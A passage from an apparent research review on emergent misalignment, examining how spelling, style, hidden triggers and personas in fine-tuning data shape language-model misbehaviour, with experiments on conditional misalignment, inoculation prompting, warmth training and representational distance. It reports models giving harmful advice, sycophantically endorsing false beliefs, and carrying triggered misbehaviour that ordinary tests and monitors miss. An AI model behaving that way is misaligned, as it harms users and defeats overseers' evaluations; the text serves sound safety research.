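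Saxena suggests that more financial misbehaviour appears without the tags because ideas such as risk and return are part of so much general knowledge, which is plausible but untested. Including harmless examples as 20% of the data reduced the finance models' rates of misbehaviour without the tags to 2.5% for Qwen, 6.3% for Llama and zero for Gemma. All the finance and sports rates are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests only about 80 answers per condition, so small differences between them mean little.

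Rephrased triggers still worked, though less well on the medical Qwen model. In this test, the original instruction produced 21.8% misaligned answers, a close paraphrase 11.2% and a vaguer one 10.0%. Another Qwen model learned harmful advice with an instruction to begin each answer with "it looks like a duck". Replacing "looks" with "quacks" raised the share of misaligned answers from 17.5% to 23.8%.

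Saxena concludes that the models respond to the meaning of a trigger and not to its exact wording. The models clearly don't need the exact wording, but the evidence that they respond to meaning is weaker. Both paraphrases of the tag instruction contain the tags, and every duck phrase contains the words "a duck". A model that had learned to react only to the tags or to those words would behave in much the same way. A better test would describe the tags without including them, or mention a different bird.

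Bakman and colleagues' study of privacy advice came closer to separating the effect of words from that of meaning. They identified the 20 words in the questions that most strongly triggered the learned behaviour, then had a model paraphrase the questions with or without them. Keeping those words generally brought the rate of misaligned answers back towards its original level. Removing them lowered the rate, but not to the level of the untrained models. Both the particular words and the general meaning seem to contribute to triggering the behaviour.

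### Misbehaviour that ordinary tests miss

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues examined three common ways to prevent emergent misalignment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). With each method, models did much better on ordinary questions but could still misbehave when a prompt resembled the harmful training data.

The simplest method is to dilute the harmful data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the eight ordinary questions, including one from a user bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, said in an interview with Qureshi (2026) that such a model suggests freelancing to someone who wants to make money quickly, but suggests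 stealing cargo from ships if the person wants to make money quickly in the maritime industry.

They also mixed Betley and colleagues' insecure code with harmless conversations. To bring back the setting of the code, they used a system prompt (standing instructions that come before a conversation) that asked for every answer as a piece of Python text. The misaligned answers rose sharply:

| Share of insecure code in the data | GPT-4o with the coding prompt | GPT-4.1 with the coding prompt |
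| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Without the coding prompt, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when only a tenth of the data was harmless. In the original experiment, which used no harmless data, GPT-4o's rate on ordinary questions was 20%. A small amount of harmless data can therefore keep ordinary tests from detecting bad behaviour the model has learned, much as in the toy model, and even a much larger amount may not remove that behaviour.

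Training on harmless conversations after the harmful training reduced misaligned answers more than mixing the two. After 10,000 harmless conversations, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. With the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, which is small but about ten times the rate without the prompt. The harmless conversations didn't include the coding prompt, so they evidently weakened the behaviour even when the prompt was present.

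The last method changes the training requests so that the bad answers look acceptable. In an early example, Betley and colleagues trained models on insecure code that users had requested for a security class, and found no broad misalignment. When Dubiński and colleagues put the eight questions in a similar classroom setting, 7.1% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% of GPT-4o's. The original result still holds for ordinary questions, but for GPT-4.1 the educational framing partly confined the misalignment to similar settings instead of preventing it.

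In a follow-up experiment, they trained two models on wrong trivia answers from different sources, some of which were more probable under each model than others. The less probable the training text was under a model, the more misaligned that model became when the trigger was present. Misspelled answers are improbable under most models, so training on them might tie the learned behaviour more closely to the context in which it was learned. However, the answers in this experiment differed in source, not spelling.

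### Accidental triggers in ordinary training

A spelling, dialect or wording can become a trigger without anyone planting harmful examples. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced several odd habits of Tülu 3, an open model with public training data, to coincidences in that data. For example, the word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times, and 85% of those uses come from a single set of coding exercises. Tülu 3 sometimes answers formally worded questions with code that nobody asked for.

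Their mathematics example is closer to spelling, because it changes how a question is written but not its meaning. In one set of mathematics problems, 23% of the questions contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics sets. Many of the answers in that set use a Python tool that Tülu 3 doesn't have. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to other mathematics questions, the model tried to use the tool 50% more often, and its accuracy fell because it made up the tool's results. Later reinforcement learning on mathematics, which rewards correct answers, didn't remove this behaviour.

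About 250 examples were enough to teach Tülu 3 to correct false claims in questions such as "When did James Watt invent the aeroplane?" But the model then also denied true claims, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Training with fewer corrections, or adding questions with true claims, reduced these false denials, and the model still rejected more than 90% of the false claims.

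In another accidental case, the trigger was a model's default system prompt. The experimenter fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 supposedly harmless conversations, intending to use it as a well-behaved comparison. The conversations had no system prompt, so each automatically received Qwen's default one, which identifies the model as Qwen, made by Alibaba Cloud. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 5.0% of the time with that identity sentence and 2.1% of the time without it. The original model gave none in either case.

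Two more training runs produced similar gaps. But the sentence also made the model less coherent, and when the experimenter counted incoherent answers as harmless, the first gap shrank from 2.9 to 1.7 points. The effect came almost entirely from 18 extra questions asking for practical advice, and was close to zero on the standard eight. The data may not have been entirely harmless, since some earlier turns in the conversations came from older, less careful models. This case is good evidence that a constant, unnoticed feature of the training text can become a trigger, but weaker evidence that harmless text caused the misbehaviour.

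*Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* reports a related effect, also in Qwen models. Models that learned to write insecure code under the default prompt were significantly less misaligned when tested with a different, equally bland prompt ("You are a helpful assistant") than models trained and tested with the same bland prompt. Experiments on spelling could have the same problem. If a model trained on misspelled text shows the learned behaviour less strongly on clean text than a model trained on clean text does, the reason may be the mismatch between its training and test text.

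### Whether a trigger needs a meaning

A typo usually has no meaning of its own, so it matters whether a trigger has to be related to the behaviour it controls. Inoculation prompting can be used to test this. In this method, a developer who has to train on bad answers adds a prompt that asks for bad behaviour, then removes it after training. The developer hopes the model will treat the bad answers as obedience to the prompt and won't become worse in general.

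A 2026 experiment compared meaningful and meaningless prompts of this kind by training copies of Qwen2.5-14B on the same bad medical advice. For one copy, every training example included a prompt calling the model a malicious, evil assistant. For another, every example included one of three unrelated facts, such as that Iceland has no mosquitoes. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to the eight standard questions under different test prompts. The last column is for the original model, which was not trained on the medical advice.

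| Test prompt | Trained with the "malicious" prompt | Trained with unrelated facts | Original model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.0 | 0.4 | not reported |
| The "malicious" prompt | 36.8 | not reported | 39.7 |
| A fact from training | not reported | 22.6 | 0.2 |
| The opposite of that fact | not reported | 22.9 | 0.0 |
| New, unrelated facts | 0.1–0.3 | 17.3–24.5 | 0.0 |

The "malicious" prompt made the original model misbehave just as often, so its effect on the trained copy is not evidence of a new trigger. The unrelated facts had almost no effect on the original model but brought out the bad behaviour after training, as did facts about Venus, pianos and the Sahara that the model had never seen in training. With an instruction to answer in complete sentences, the trained model misbehaved only 0.3% of the time. The trigger therefore seems to have been a plain factual statement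 on any subject.

A trigger can thus be unrelated to the behaviour and apply to a whole class of text. By analogy, a model trained on one set of misspellings might react to others it had never seen. This would make the trigger easier to find in tests and easier for ordinary users to set off by accident. The evidence is narrow, though, because the experiment used one model and one set of bad advice, and relied on a single instruction to show that the trigger was limited to factual statements.

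The meaningless prompt also confined the misalignment less reliably than the malicious one. On 41 other questions unrelated to medicine, asked with no prompt, the copy trained with a prompt of unrelated facts gave misaligned answers 14.3% of the time, compared with 3.6% for the copy trained with the "malicious" prompt and 37.4% for one trained without any prompt. The experimenter also measured the models internally, along a direction associated with misalignment. With their training prompts restored, the two prompted copies were about equally close to the misaligned model, so both had kept much of the misalignment.

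Irrelevant prompts had similar effects in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, where they suppressed at least one learned trait outside the training setting in seven of nine comparisons. In one of the other two, where the models learned to write Spanish in capital letters, irrelevant prompts unexpectedly made the traits spread further. Most of the results come from a single training run each. Rewording a prompt in thousands of ways usually made the behaviour depend less on the prompt, so the trait appeared more often without it.

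A prompt's meaning still matters in some cases, but an instruction against a behaviour can also trigger it. Dubiński and colleagues trained models to take on Adolf Hitler's persona, using a prompt about adopting an unexpected character. Without a system prompt, the models almost never claimed to be Hitler. They often did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters, or merely to be funny when role-playing, although the rates varied greatly between training runs. With a different training prompt, only very similar wording triggered the persona. Nobody can yet predict from a training prompt alone how wide a range of prompts will trigger the behaviour.

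### Breaking the link between form and behaviour

If a form becomes a trigger because it appears only with bad answers, the natural remedy is to show it with good ones too. Mai and Kaczér (2026) tested this in *ContextLift* by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad security, legal or medical advice, plus ordinary requests with good answers, equal to 20% of the harmful data. The model then gave few misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but the rate rose sharply when a question began with one sentence about the user's situation in the relevant field.

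As a remedy, Mai and Kaczér replaced half of the good examples with copies of the other half, and added a sentence from a random training request to each copy. The good answers and the total amount of data stayed the same. They also tried copies with no added sentence and copies with sentences from everyday conversations. The table shows misaligned answers to questions that began with a sentence about the field.

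| Good examples added | Security | Legal | Medical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary requests | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Half copied without a sentence | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
| Half copied with everyday sentences | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Half copied with sentences from the training data | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

Repeating the good examples had no effect on its own. Sentences from the training data helped most, but everyday sentences provided much of the benefit. The model still gave bad advice more than 90% of the time when asked for advice in the field it had trained on. It had learned to rely more on the request and less on the surrounding text.

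The same approach might work for spelling if developers who have to train on misspelled text add good examples in the same spelling. Xiao and colleagues used 50 refusals to do this for poems and lists. The everyday sentences suggest that the added text may not need to match the original distortion exactly. But Mai and Kaczér tested only one model, using cues that described a situation, and they warn that their method covers only the cues in the added examples.

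Another option is *consistency training*, which trains a model to answer alike with and without the trigger. It also works to some extent on triggers left out of the training. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) combined it with inoculation prompting and tested 17 other prompts, including paraphrases of the training prompt and indirect descriptions of a character. Models trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers at most 4% of the time on all but one of these prompts. The exception was the most explicit request for malicious behaviour. For spelling, a developer would pair clean and misspelled versions of the same request, much as Kojima and colleagues did to make models read typos better.

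## What a way of writing tells the model about the character it plays

A trigger controls when a learned behaviour appears. The form of the training text may also affect which behaviour a model learns, because people who write differently tend to differ in other ways. A reader who sees an answer full of swearing, endearments or Victorian vocabulary can guess a lot about the writer. If a model has learned similar associations, then training it to write like a certain sort of person could give it some of that person's attitudes.

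A model's persona is the character whose habits and attitudes its answers express. Many researchers explain emergent misalignment as a change of persona, although others dispute this. The persona explanation makes fairly clear predictions about misspelled text.

### Training text as evidence about a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns in pretraining to predict how all sorts of people would behave, because it has to continue text by and about them. Later training refines one character, the Assistant, who answers the user. To predict the effect of training on a response *y* to a prompt *x*, they recommend asking, "What sort of character would say *y* in response to *x*?" The training should make the Assistant more like that character.

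Someone who slips security holes into code without a warning is probably malicious or careless about other people, while someone who writes insecure code because a teacher asked for it is just being helpful. This would explain why Betley and colleagues' models learned different things from the same code.

In its formal version, *The Persona Selection Model* treats training as a Bayesian update. The model starts with a weight on each of many possible characters, and every example raises the weights of the characters likely to have written it. For a hostile and a friendly character,

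new odds of hostile = old odds × P(text | hostile) ÷ P(text | friendly),

where P(text | hostile) is the probability that a hostile character would write that text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old odds are 1 to 99. If both characters are equally likely to make a typo, a typo leaves the odds unchanged. If the hostile one is three times as likely to swear, swearing raises the odds to 3 to 99, or about 3%. The content matters as well. If a hostile character is also only half as likely to give a helpful answer, a helpful answer full of swearing takes the odds to 1.5 to 99, or about 1.5%.

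Real fine-tuning may not follow this formula exactly, and Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their explanation is. The explanation is also rather flexible. They discuss several behaviours that don't look human, such as a model contradicting itself about 3 + 5, and find a way to reconcile each with the theory.

### Persona features inside models

The strongest evidence comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal vectors into features, many of which people can interpret. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice and looked for features that became more active on unrelated test questions. They picked 1,000 candidates from 2.1 million features, then added each one to the original model's vectors to see whether it caused bad behaviour.

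One feature had a particularly strong effect. In ordinary text, it responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters, including a Nazi war criminal and a fictional villain. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced such answers. Reasoning models that the researchers had rewarded for bad answers sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) recommends, much as Marks and colleagues do, asking what sort of person would be good at the training task and how that person would behave elsewhere.

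Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found a persona direction in the open Qwen2.5 models. Removing it from one misaligned model cut bad answers from 21% to 10%. When they transplanted it into another model that shared only pretraining with the first, 2.8% of answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction. The direction therefore causes only part of the misbehaviour, and transplanting it had a small effect.

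Several of the ten features that most affect misalignment in GPT-4o concern style at least as much as values. They include sarcasm, understatement, scathing reviews and first-person narrative. GPT-4o's sarcasm features became more active after training on obviously wrong advice, and an understatement feature became more active after training on subtly wrong advice. If a tone and a tendency to give bad advice share a feature, training on the tone could strengthen the tendency. But OpenAI's experiments changed the content of the advice, so they don't show whether changing the tone alone would have this effect.

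### What a typo reveals about its writer

Under the persona explanation, random typos should teach a model little about values, because kind and unkind people both make them. A style that people associate with a particular group or attitude should teach it more.

AI assistants almost never misspell words, so a misspelled answer is strong evidence that the character writing it is not the polished Assistant, though it gives little indication of who the character is instead. Suppose that ordinary writers on the web would give bad answers to 2% of the test questions. Training that replaced the Assistant with an average web writer would then raise the rate of bad answers from about zero to 2%. The resulting model would be somewhat less reliable, but it would not have the goal of enslaving humanity. If the training answers are helpful, the rate should be lower still, because they are more likely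 to come from the more helpful of the web's bad spellers.

Deliberate misspellings are more informative about the writer than accidental ones. Leetspeak suggests a gamer or a hacker, and "u" for "you" suggests somebody texting. Old spellings such as "shew" and "to-day" suggest a writer from another century. So two distortions that change the same number of letters could have different effects on a model's values.

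Very heavy distortion could also change a model's behaviour without changing its persona. Marks and colleagues discuss strings of apparent gibberish that make models comply with harmful requests. They think such a string disrupts the model's portrayal of the Assistant, as getting an author drunk would spoil the characters in a story, rather than making the Assistant a more compliant character. Bad answers after training on garbled text could have a similar cause.

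### Swearing with the same facts

*Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* (Hunter, 2025) describes an experiment that came close to changing only the style of the training text. Hunter asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to describe topics from a list of Wikipedia titles, then had another model add frequent swearing to the answers while keeping the facts the same. Two models checked the rewrites and rejected any that insulted the reader, disparaged a people or place, or added speculation. About 2,000 rewrites passed. Hunter trained one copy of Llama on these rewrites and another on the original polite answers.

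Hunter then asked both copies Betley and colleagues' questions and read the 75 answers from the swearing model that a judge model had rated worst. Ten were clearly malicious, and two more were selfish but not malicious. The model trained on polite answers gave no malicious ones. In one malicious answer, the swearing model, offered a wish, demanded that the user track down a woman who had left it.

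Most of the 75 answers were much milder. Another wish was for the FBI's complete file on the rock band The Doors, and the judge scored that answer 0 out of 100 for alignment. As ruler of the world, the model often proposed left-wing policies such as a global minimum wage. Hunter concluded that all the answers suited a person who swears a lot, and that even the harmful ones were more like ordinary human nastiness than the cartoonish evil of models trained on insecure code. This is roughly what the persona explanation predicts.

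The evidence is thin. The ten came from the model's 75 worst answers, so they don't give a rate for all its answers. Hunter did nearly all the rating alone, with relatives checking ten of the decisions. The swearing model was also less coherent, which can raise misalignment scores by itself. Although the facts stayed the same, swearing usually expresses an attitude to the subject, which a random typo doesn't.

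Hunter also noticed that ordinary models became misaligned when a prompt made them swear, without any extra training, so the association between swearing and misalignment evidently existed beforehand. A simpler explanation may therefore be that training only taught the model to swear, and each swear word then made a nasty continuation more likely. Hunter proposed testing this by giving the original model the swearing model's answers up to the first swear word and letting it finish them. If its endings were just as nasty, training may have changed only the choice of words.

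In a later draft, *Geometric structure of emergent misalignment*, Hunter compared the internal directions associated with misbehaviour in several Llama models. The direction from the swearing model had a cosine of 0.41 with one from a model trained on malicious data, but −0.24 with one from a model trained on bad medical advice. Swearing and bad medical advice therefore seem to change a model in different ways, and a monitor built to detect one could miss the other. However, the draft is inconsistent about how much the different kinds of misalignment have in common, as Hunter describes a dominant shared component in the introduction but rejects one in the results section.

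### When the judge dislikes the style

Hunter's first judge model gave low scores to answers that were crude but harmless. For example, it gave 10 out of 100 to a foul-mouthed description of the seed vault in Svalbard, written in reply to a user who said they were bored.

Hunter switched to another judge and told it to ignore swearing and consider only the substance of each answer. A trial on the polite and rewritten training answers showed that this reduced the bias but did not remove it. Answers that differed only in their swear words now scored better, but acceptable answers in a generally gruff or cheeky tone still lost marks. Hunter therefore read the worst-rated answers instead of relying on the automatic scores, which had suggested far more misalignment.

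The same bias could affect the scores of misspelled answers, even if the judge's instructions don't mention spelling. Before training anything, an experimenter can measure it by adding typos to a set of harmless answers and having the judge score both versions. If the misspelled versions score eight points lower on average, an eight-point gap between two trained models may reflect only the judge's bias. The set should also include some harmful answers, since typos could make a threat look like a joke and raise its score.

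### Warmer answers with more errors

Most people like a warm style, so any harm it does is harder to blame on a link with bad behaviour. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 answers from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer tone. They trained five models on the rewritten answers, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, and tested them on trivia, popular misconceptions, medical questions and conspiracy theories.

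The original models got between 4 and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase depended on what else the user said:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors after warmth training |
| --- | --- |
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 points |
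| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

In one example, a user who felt sad suggested that the Earth was flat. The original model corrected the mistake, while the warm one offered sympathy and agreed. Overall, warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to endorse a user's false belief.

Several comparisons link the errors to warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style, and their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. So neither fine-tuning nor a change of style was harmful in itself. The warm models gave shorter answers, but this explained little of the effect. Four of the five did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the smallest Llama did worse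 on only one. Warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

The rewriting may have changed more than the style. The instructions in Ibrahim and colleagues' 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, required GPT-4o to preserve every fact, but also to reassure users and validate their feelings. Validating feelings is a way of treating people as well as a way of writing, so the model was partly learning how to treat people. After practising this in thousands of answers, a model may well start validating beliefs too.

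The results fit the persona explanation well, since close friends often soften hard truths, especially when someone is sad. When Ibrahim and colleagues instructed the original models to be warm, some of the same errors appeared, though less consistently, so the models already partly associated warmth with these errors before the warmth training. The researchers suggest that the association comes either from human conversations, where warmth and honesty often conflict, or from preference training in which raters rewarded warmth over accuracy. It would be a trait of a character the model learned in pretraining only if it came from the human conversations.

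### Disagreeable users and calm answers

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that warmth training can weaken refusals, at least in smaller models, and that the users in the training conversations affect the result. "Low-agreeableness" in the title describes these users, not the model, and is a term from personality psychology for people who are sceptical, blunt and hard to pressure.

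Their first experiment compared existing collections of conversations. The table shows the percentage of 300 harmful requests that each model answered after training.

| Training conversations | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40.0 | 59.7 | 36.7 | 94.3 |
| Ordinary empathetic conversations | 75.0 | 88.3 | 59.0 | 89.7 |
| Conversations with disagreeable users | 36.0 | 43.3 | 34.3 | 51.3 |

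These collections differ in more than the users' manners, so Cheung and Yang also rewrote a single collection in several ways. When they made only the answers warmer, two of the four models gave more unsafe answers than before training. When they made the users disagreeable and the answers warm and calming, all four became safer and sounded warmer than the original models. But after correction for multiple comparisons, the advantage over warm answers alone on the 300 requests was significant only for Llama.

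Models trained on disagreeable users and unaltered answers were also safer than those trained on warm answers. The style of the requests alone may have changed what these models learned, or they may have been safer simply because they had not trained on warm answers. Cheung and Yang can't distinguish these explanations because they trained no model on the unaltered conversations.

The scoring is also open to doubt, because style can bias a simple word search just as it biases a judge model. An answer counted as unsafe unless it contained one of about 30 stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". A model that has learned to calm people down may apologise more often, and would then score as safer even if it refused no more requests.

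Cheung and Yang suggest that warmth and compliance point in similar directions inside a model, and that disagreeable users help to separate them. Their measurements give this little support. In Llama, training on warm answers alone reduced the overlap from 0.85 to 0.029, and their method reduced it to 0.026. Such a small gap could hardly explain the difference in safety.

### Old bird names, odd tastes and toilet humour

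In three other experiments, harmless answers had broad effects, but the content changed along with the form.

The first, by Betley and colleagues, used outdated bird names. According to Marks and colleagues, a model trained to use them can answer unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, such as by saying that the United States has 38 states (which was true from 1876 to 1889). Using an old name is fairly close to a change of form, because it refers to the same bird as the modern one. But the old name is a different word, and it carries information about when the writer lived. A random typo doesn't carry that information, although consistently old-fashioned spelling would. Training a model on modern facts in nineteenth-century spelling would be an easy way to test whether spelling can have the same effect.

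In a 2025 experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to express a liking for music, buildings and atmospheres that most people dislike, and then gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on the usual questions. Training on popular tastes had a much smaller effect. The experimenter had chosen the unpopular tastes because models that were already misaligned tended to express them, so the association seems to work in both directions. The experiment shows that training answers need not be harmful to cause misalignment, but it reveals little about spelling because it changed the opinions in the answers rather than their form.

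*Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* (2025) was partly a joke, but its experiment is relevant to misspelled text. It trained GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, on 200 correct but scatological answers. For instance, the model learned to say "Dog poo" when asked what one might find on a pavement. The trained model occasionally gave harmful answers to the standard questions, such as telling a user to mix household cleaning products. It did this more often than the original model or one trained on ordinary answers to the same training questions. Here too, the content changed along with the tone, since "dog poo" and "leaves" are different answers.

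### Strange text or a strange character

The scatological answers were also much harder for the model to predict. Its loss started at about 6 nats on them and about 3 on the ordinary answers, and both fell to about 1 during training. (A nat is a unit of surprise. If these losses are averages per token, 6 nats corresponds to a typical probability of 1 in 400 for the correct token, and 3 nats to 1 in 20.) The scatological training therefore had to change the model more, which could explain some of the difference in harmful answers.

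One reader of the post proposed that models represent normal behaviour and aligned behaviour in partly the same way, so pushing a model towards anything abnormal also makes it somewhat misaligned. Misspelled answers are highly abnormal for an AI assistant, so under this hypothesis they should do harm whatever sort of person they suggest, whereas under the persona explanation random typos should do little.

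A second reader trained the same model on mystical answers to the same questions. One answer described excrement on a pavement as "the same awareness that appears as the walker". The loss started even higher, at about 7 nats, yet the model became less misaligned than the scatological one. This favours the persona explanation, because a mystic is a strange character but not an obviously hostile one. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models also support it, because a warm tone is close to normal for an assistant and still led to more errors. But the mystical answers also differed in content, and a single quick run with so few examples can't settle the matter.

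### Dialect and plain misspelling

Hunter also trained a Llama model on answers in African American English. This is a good test of the persona explanation because Hofmann and colleagues showed that language models associate the dialect with negative stereotypes. If training in the dialect made a model behave worse, the cause would be prejudice against its speakers in the pretraining data, not the dialect itself.

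The result appears reassuring, since a figure caption in *Geometric structure of emergent misalignment* lists the dialect model among the aligned ones. This would mean that social stigma alone is not enough to cause emergent misalignment, and that swearing causes it because people associate swearing with aggression in particular. However, a label in an unfinished draft is weak evidence for these conclusions. In *There are at least 2 emergent misalignment directions*, a short post about the same research, Hunter also acknowledges that nearly all the directions came from a single training run each.

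Hunter also plans to use answers written in styles associated with autism, and to check for changes in persona that a misalignment score would miss because they aren't changes for the worse. For example, a model trained on African American English might recommend different films, and one trained on autistic styles might become more direct or more literal.

If the persona explanation is right, a model trained on helpful answers with random typos should become a helpful but careless writer. It would probably still refuse harmful requests but might check its facts less, much as the warm models kept refusing but became less accurate. A test of accuracy might then detect the change, but tests of refusals and hostility would not. Alajrami and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this prediction, because its clean answers gave no sign that the Assistant was careless.

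A better test would train three copies of one model on the same harmless answers, written with random typos for the first copy, internet slang for the second and nineteenth-century spelling for the third. The experimenter would adjust the amount of distortion until all three versions had the same starting loss, so that each was equally unfamiliar to the model. If the three copies gave the same kinds of bad answers equally often, unfamiliarity would be the likelier cause. If the random typos had little effect but the other two copies each became more like the kind of person who writes that way, the model would be learning from the character that the style suggests.

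## How format and length change how far misbehaviour spreads

Under the persona explanation, the effect of odd spelling depends on what sort of person writes that way. A rival explanation, which doesn't involve a persona, is that misbehaviour learned in training spreads to a new question if the model already represented that question much like the training questions. Written form would then matter because it changes how the model represents a question.

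### Distance from the training prompts

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* supports this account with a simple measurement, made before any bad training. Let *h* be the original model's internal vector at the last token of a test prompt, and let μ be the average of the same vectors over the training prompts. Then

distance = 1 − cos(*h*, μ),

so a prompt whose vector points the same way as the average has a distance of 0.

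The researchers trained six models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. They tested the models on 822 real user prompts that leave room for a harmful answer, and GPT-5.4 scored each answer for evil from 0 to 100. The further a prompt was from the training prompts, the less evil the answers were, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. The correlation was −0.07 for the same models before the bad training, so the pattern came from the training.

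The figure of −0.73 somewhat overstates the relationship, because the researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, which hides the differences between individual prompts, and reported the layer that worked best. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of what to expect for a single question. The researchers predicted each question's alignment score after the bad training from the model's vectors before it, and explained 20 to 50% of the variation. They also found that the more the vectors of test questions and training prompts overlapped before training, the more similar the directions in which they moved. This link was strong in the middle of the network and much weaker in the last layer.

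Some prompts also leave the model more freedom than others. "What should I do about my job?" allows many more bad answers than "Translate this sentence". The open-ended prompts were also closer to the bad medical, financial and sports advice, so some of the apparent effect of distance in those cases may come from this freedom. The researchers found no such link for insecure code, where distance still predicted the scores.

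### The same bad lessons as advice and as code

The same paper contains the published experiment closest to the question of spelling, because the researchers changed the form of harmful training data while trying to keep its content. They turned bad medical advice into programming tasks, so that a question about blood donation became a request for code with fields such as "takes_dietary_supplement". They did the same with the unpopular tastes that had misaligned GPT-4.1. In the tastes data, the answer barely changed, and the model still learned to say it liked out-of-tune recorder solos, but as text returned by a small Python function. They also turned insecure code into bad advice about code.

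Every recast version caused less misalignment than its original when the researchers asked Betley and colleagues' questions. The average fall was 52.5%.

The distance between training prompts and test questions explains only part of this. The test questions are mostly ordinary prose, so prompts that ask for code are further from them than prompts that ask for advice. By that reasoning, turning insecure code into advice should have increased misalignment, but misalignment fell there too. The paper's introduction states that the advice format misaligns models more than the code format does, but this is true only of the lessons that began as advice or chat.

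Rewriting the insecure code as advice may have changed what the examples teach. In the original code, the assistant inserts a flaw without mentioning it. In the published example of the advice version, it mentions the flaw but dismisses the fix as fussy. This is still bad advice, but the assistant no longer hides the flaw, and Betley and colleagues' comparisons suggest that the intent implied by an answer affects how far misbehaviour spreads. Rewriting may also weaken examples regardless of format. Testing examples reworded in their original format would show how much rewording alone weakens them.

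The test also can't show why half of the misbehaviour disappeared. Betley and colleagues' insecure-code models misbehaved more when they had to answer in code. If the models trained on medical advice in code also misbehave more when answering in code, the new format tied the misbehaviour to code instead of weakening it.

For each trained Qwen model, the researchers calculated an internal direction that separates misaligned behaviour from normal behaviour. The directions learned from medical advice and from unpopular tastes, both in chat form, had a cosine similarity of 0.80. The directions learned from medical advice in chat form and from the same advice in code had a similarity of only 0.46. Switching from chat to code therefore changed the internal effect of the training more than switching from medical advice to unpopular tastes did.

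After researchers trained an OLMo model on bad medical advice, 4.5% of its answers were misaligned. Removing the model's own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction learned from insecure code instead raised it to 15.3%. The choice of direction could matter for safeguards.

### A persona that depends on the question

The researchers also use distance to argue against the persona explanation. They compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with the same models told to be evil or shown eight evil answers at the start of the conversation. The table gives the correlation between distance from the insecure-code prompts and the evil score.

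| | Qwen3.5 27B | Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | OLMo 3.1 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned on insecure code | −0.856 | −0.644 | −0.645 | −0.836 | −0.745 |
| Told to be evil | −0.079 | −0.280 | −0.663 | +0.693 | −0.082 |
| Shown eight evil answers | +0.228 | −0.005 | +0.773 | +0.720 | +0.429 |

The researchers conclude that fine-tuning does something fundamentally different from giving the model an evil persona, but the average of −0.082 for the evil instruction combines four very different results. In the OLMo model, the instruction produced as strong a correlation as fine-tuning.

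A bigger problem with the inference is that a single persona could also produce a strong correlation with distance. An instruction to be evil accompanies every question, so the model takes on the persona throughout, and there is no particular reason for its answers to depend on a question's distance from the insecure code. A fine-tuned model receives no such instruction and may take on the persona mainly when a question resembles its training data. Suppose the persona is active for 80% of answers to nearby questions and 10% of answers to distant ones, and gives a bad answer half the time when active. The rates of bad answers would then be 40% for nearby questions and 5% for distant ones.

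The results count against the model switching entirely to an evil character that is equally active on every question. The mismatched internal directions are probably better evidence against a single persona than the correlations are, because the same character should produce similar directions whether the model learned it from chat or from code. But the mismatch is still consistent with several personas, such as a careless doctor and a malicious programmer.

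A more direct test would be to measure the feature that OpenAI found for morally questionable characters. If the feature is active during bad answers to both nearby and distant questions, but less often for the distant ones, a persona that depends on the question would explain the pattern well. If bad answers to distant questions occur without the feature, that would count against the persona explanation.

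### Random tokens at the end of a question

Distance predicts misbehaviour much less well when only the form of a question changes slightly. The researchers added one or a few random tokens to the end of each of the eight standard questions, in 200 variants, and sampled 30 answers to each variant. These additions barely change a question's meaning, yet the average evil scores varied by 52 to 74 points, depending on the model.

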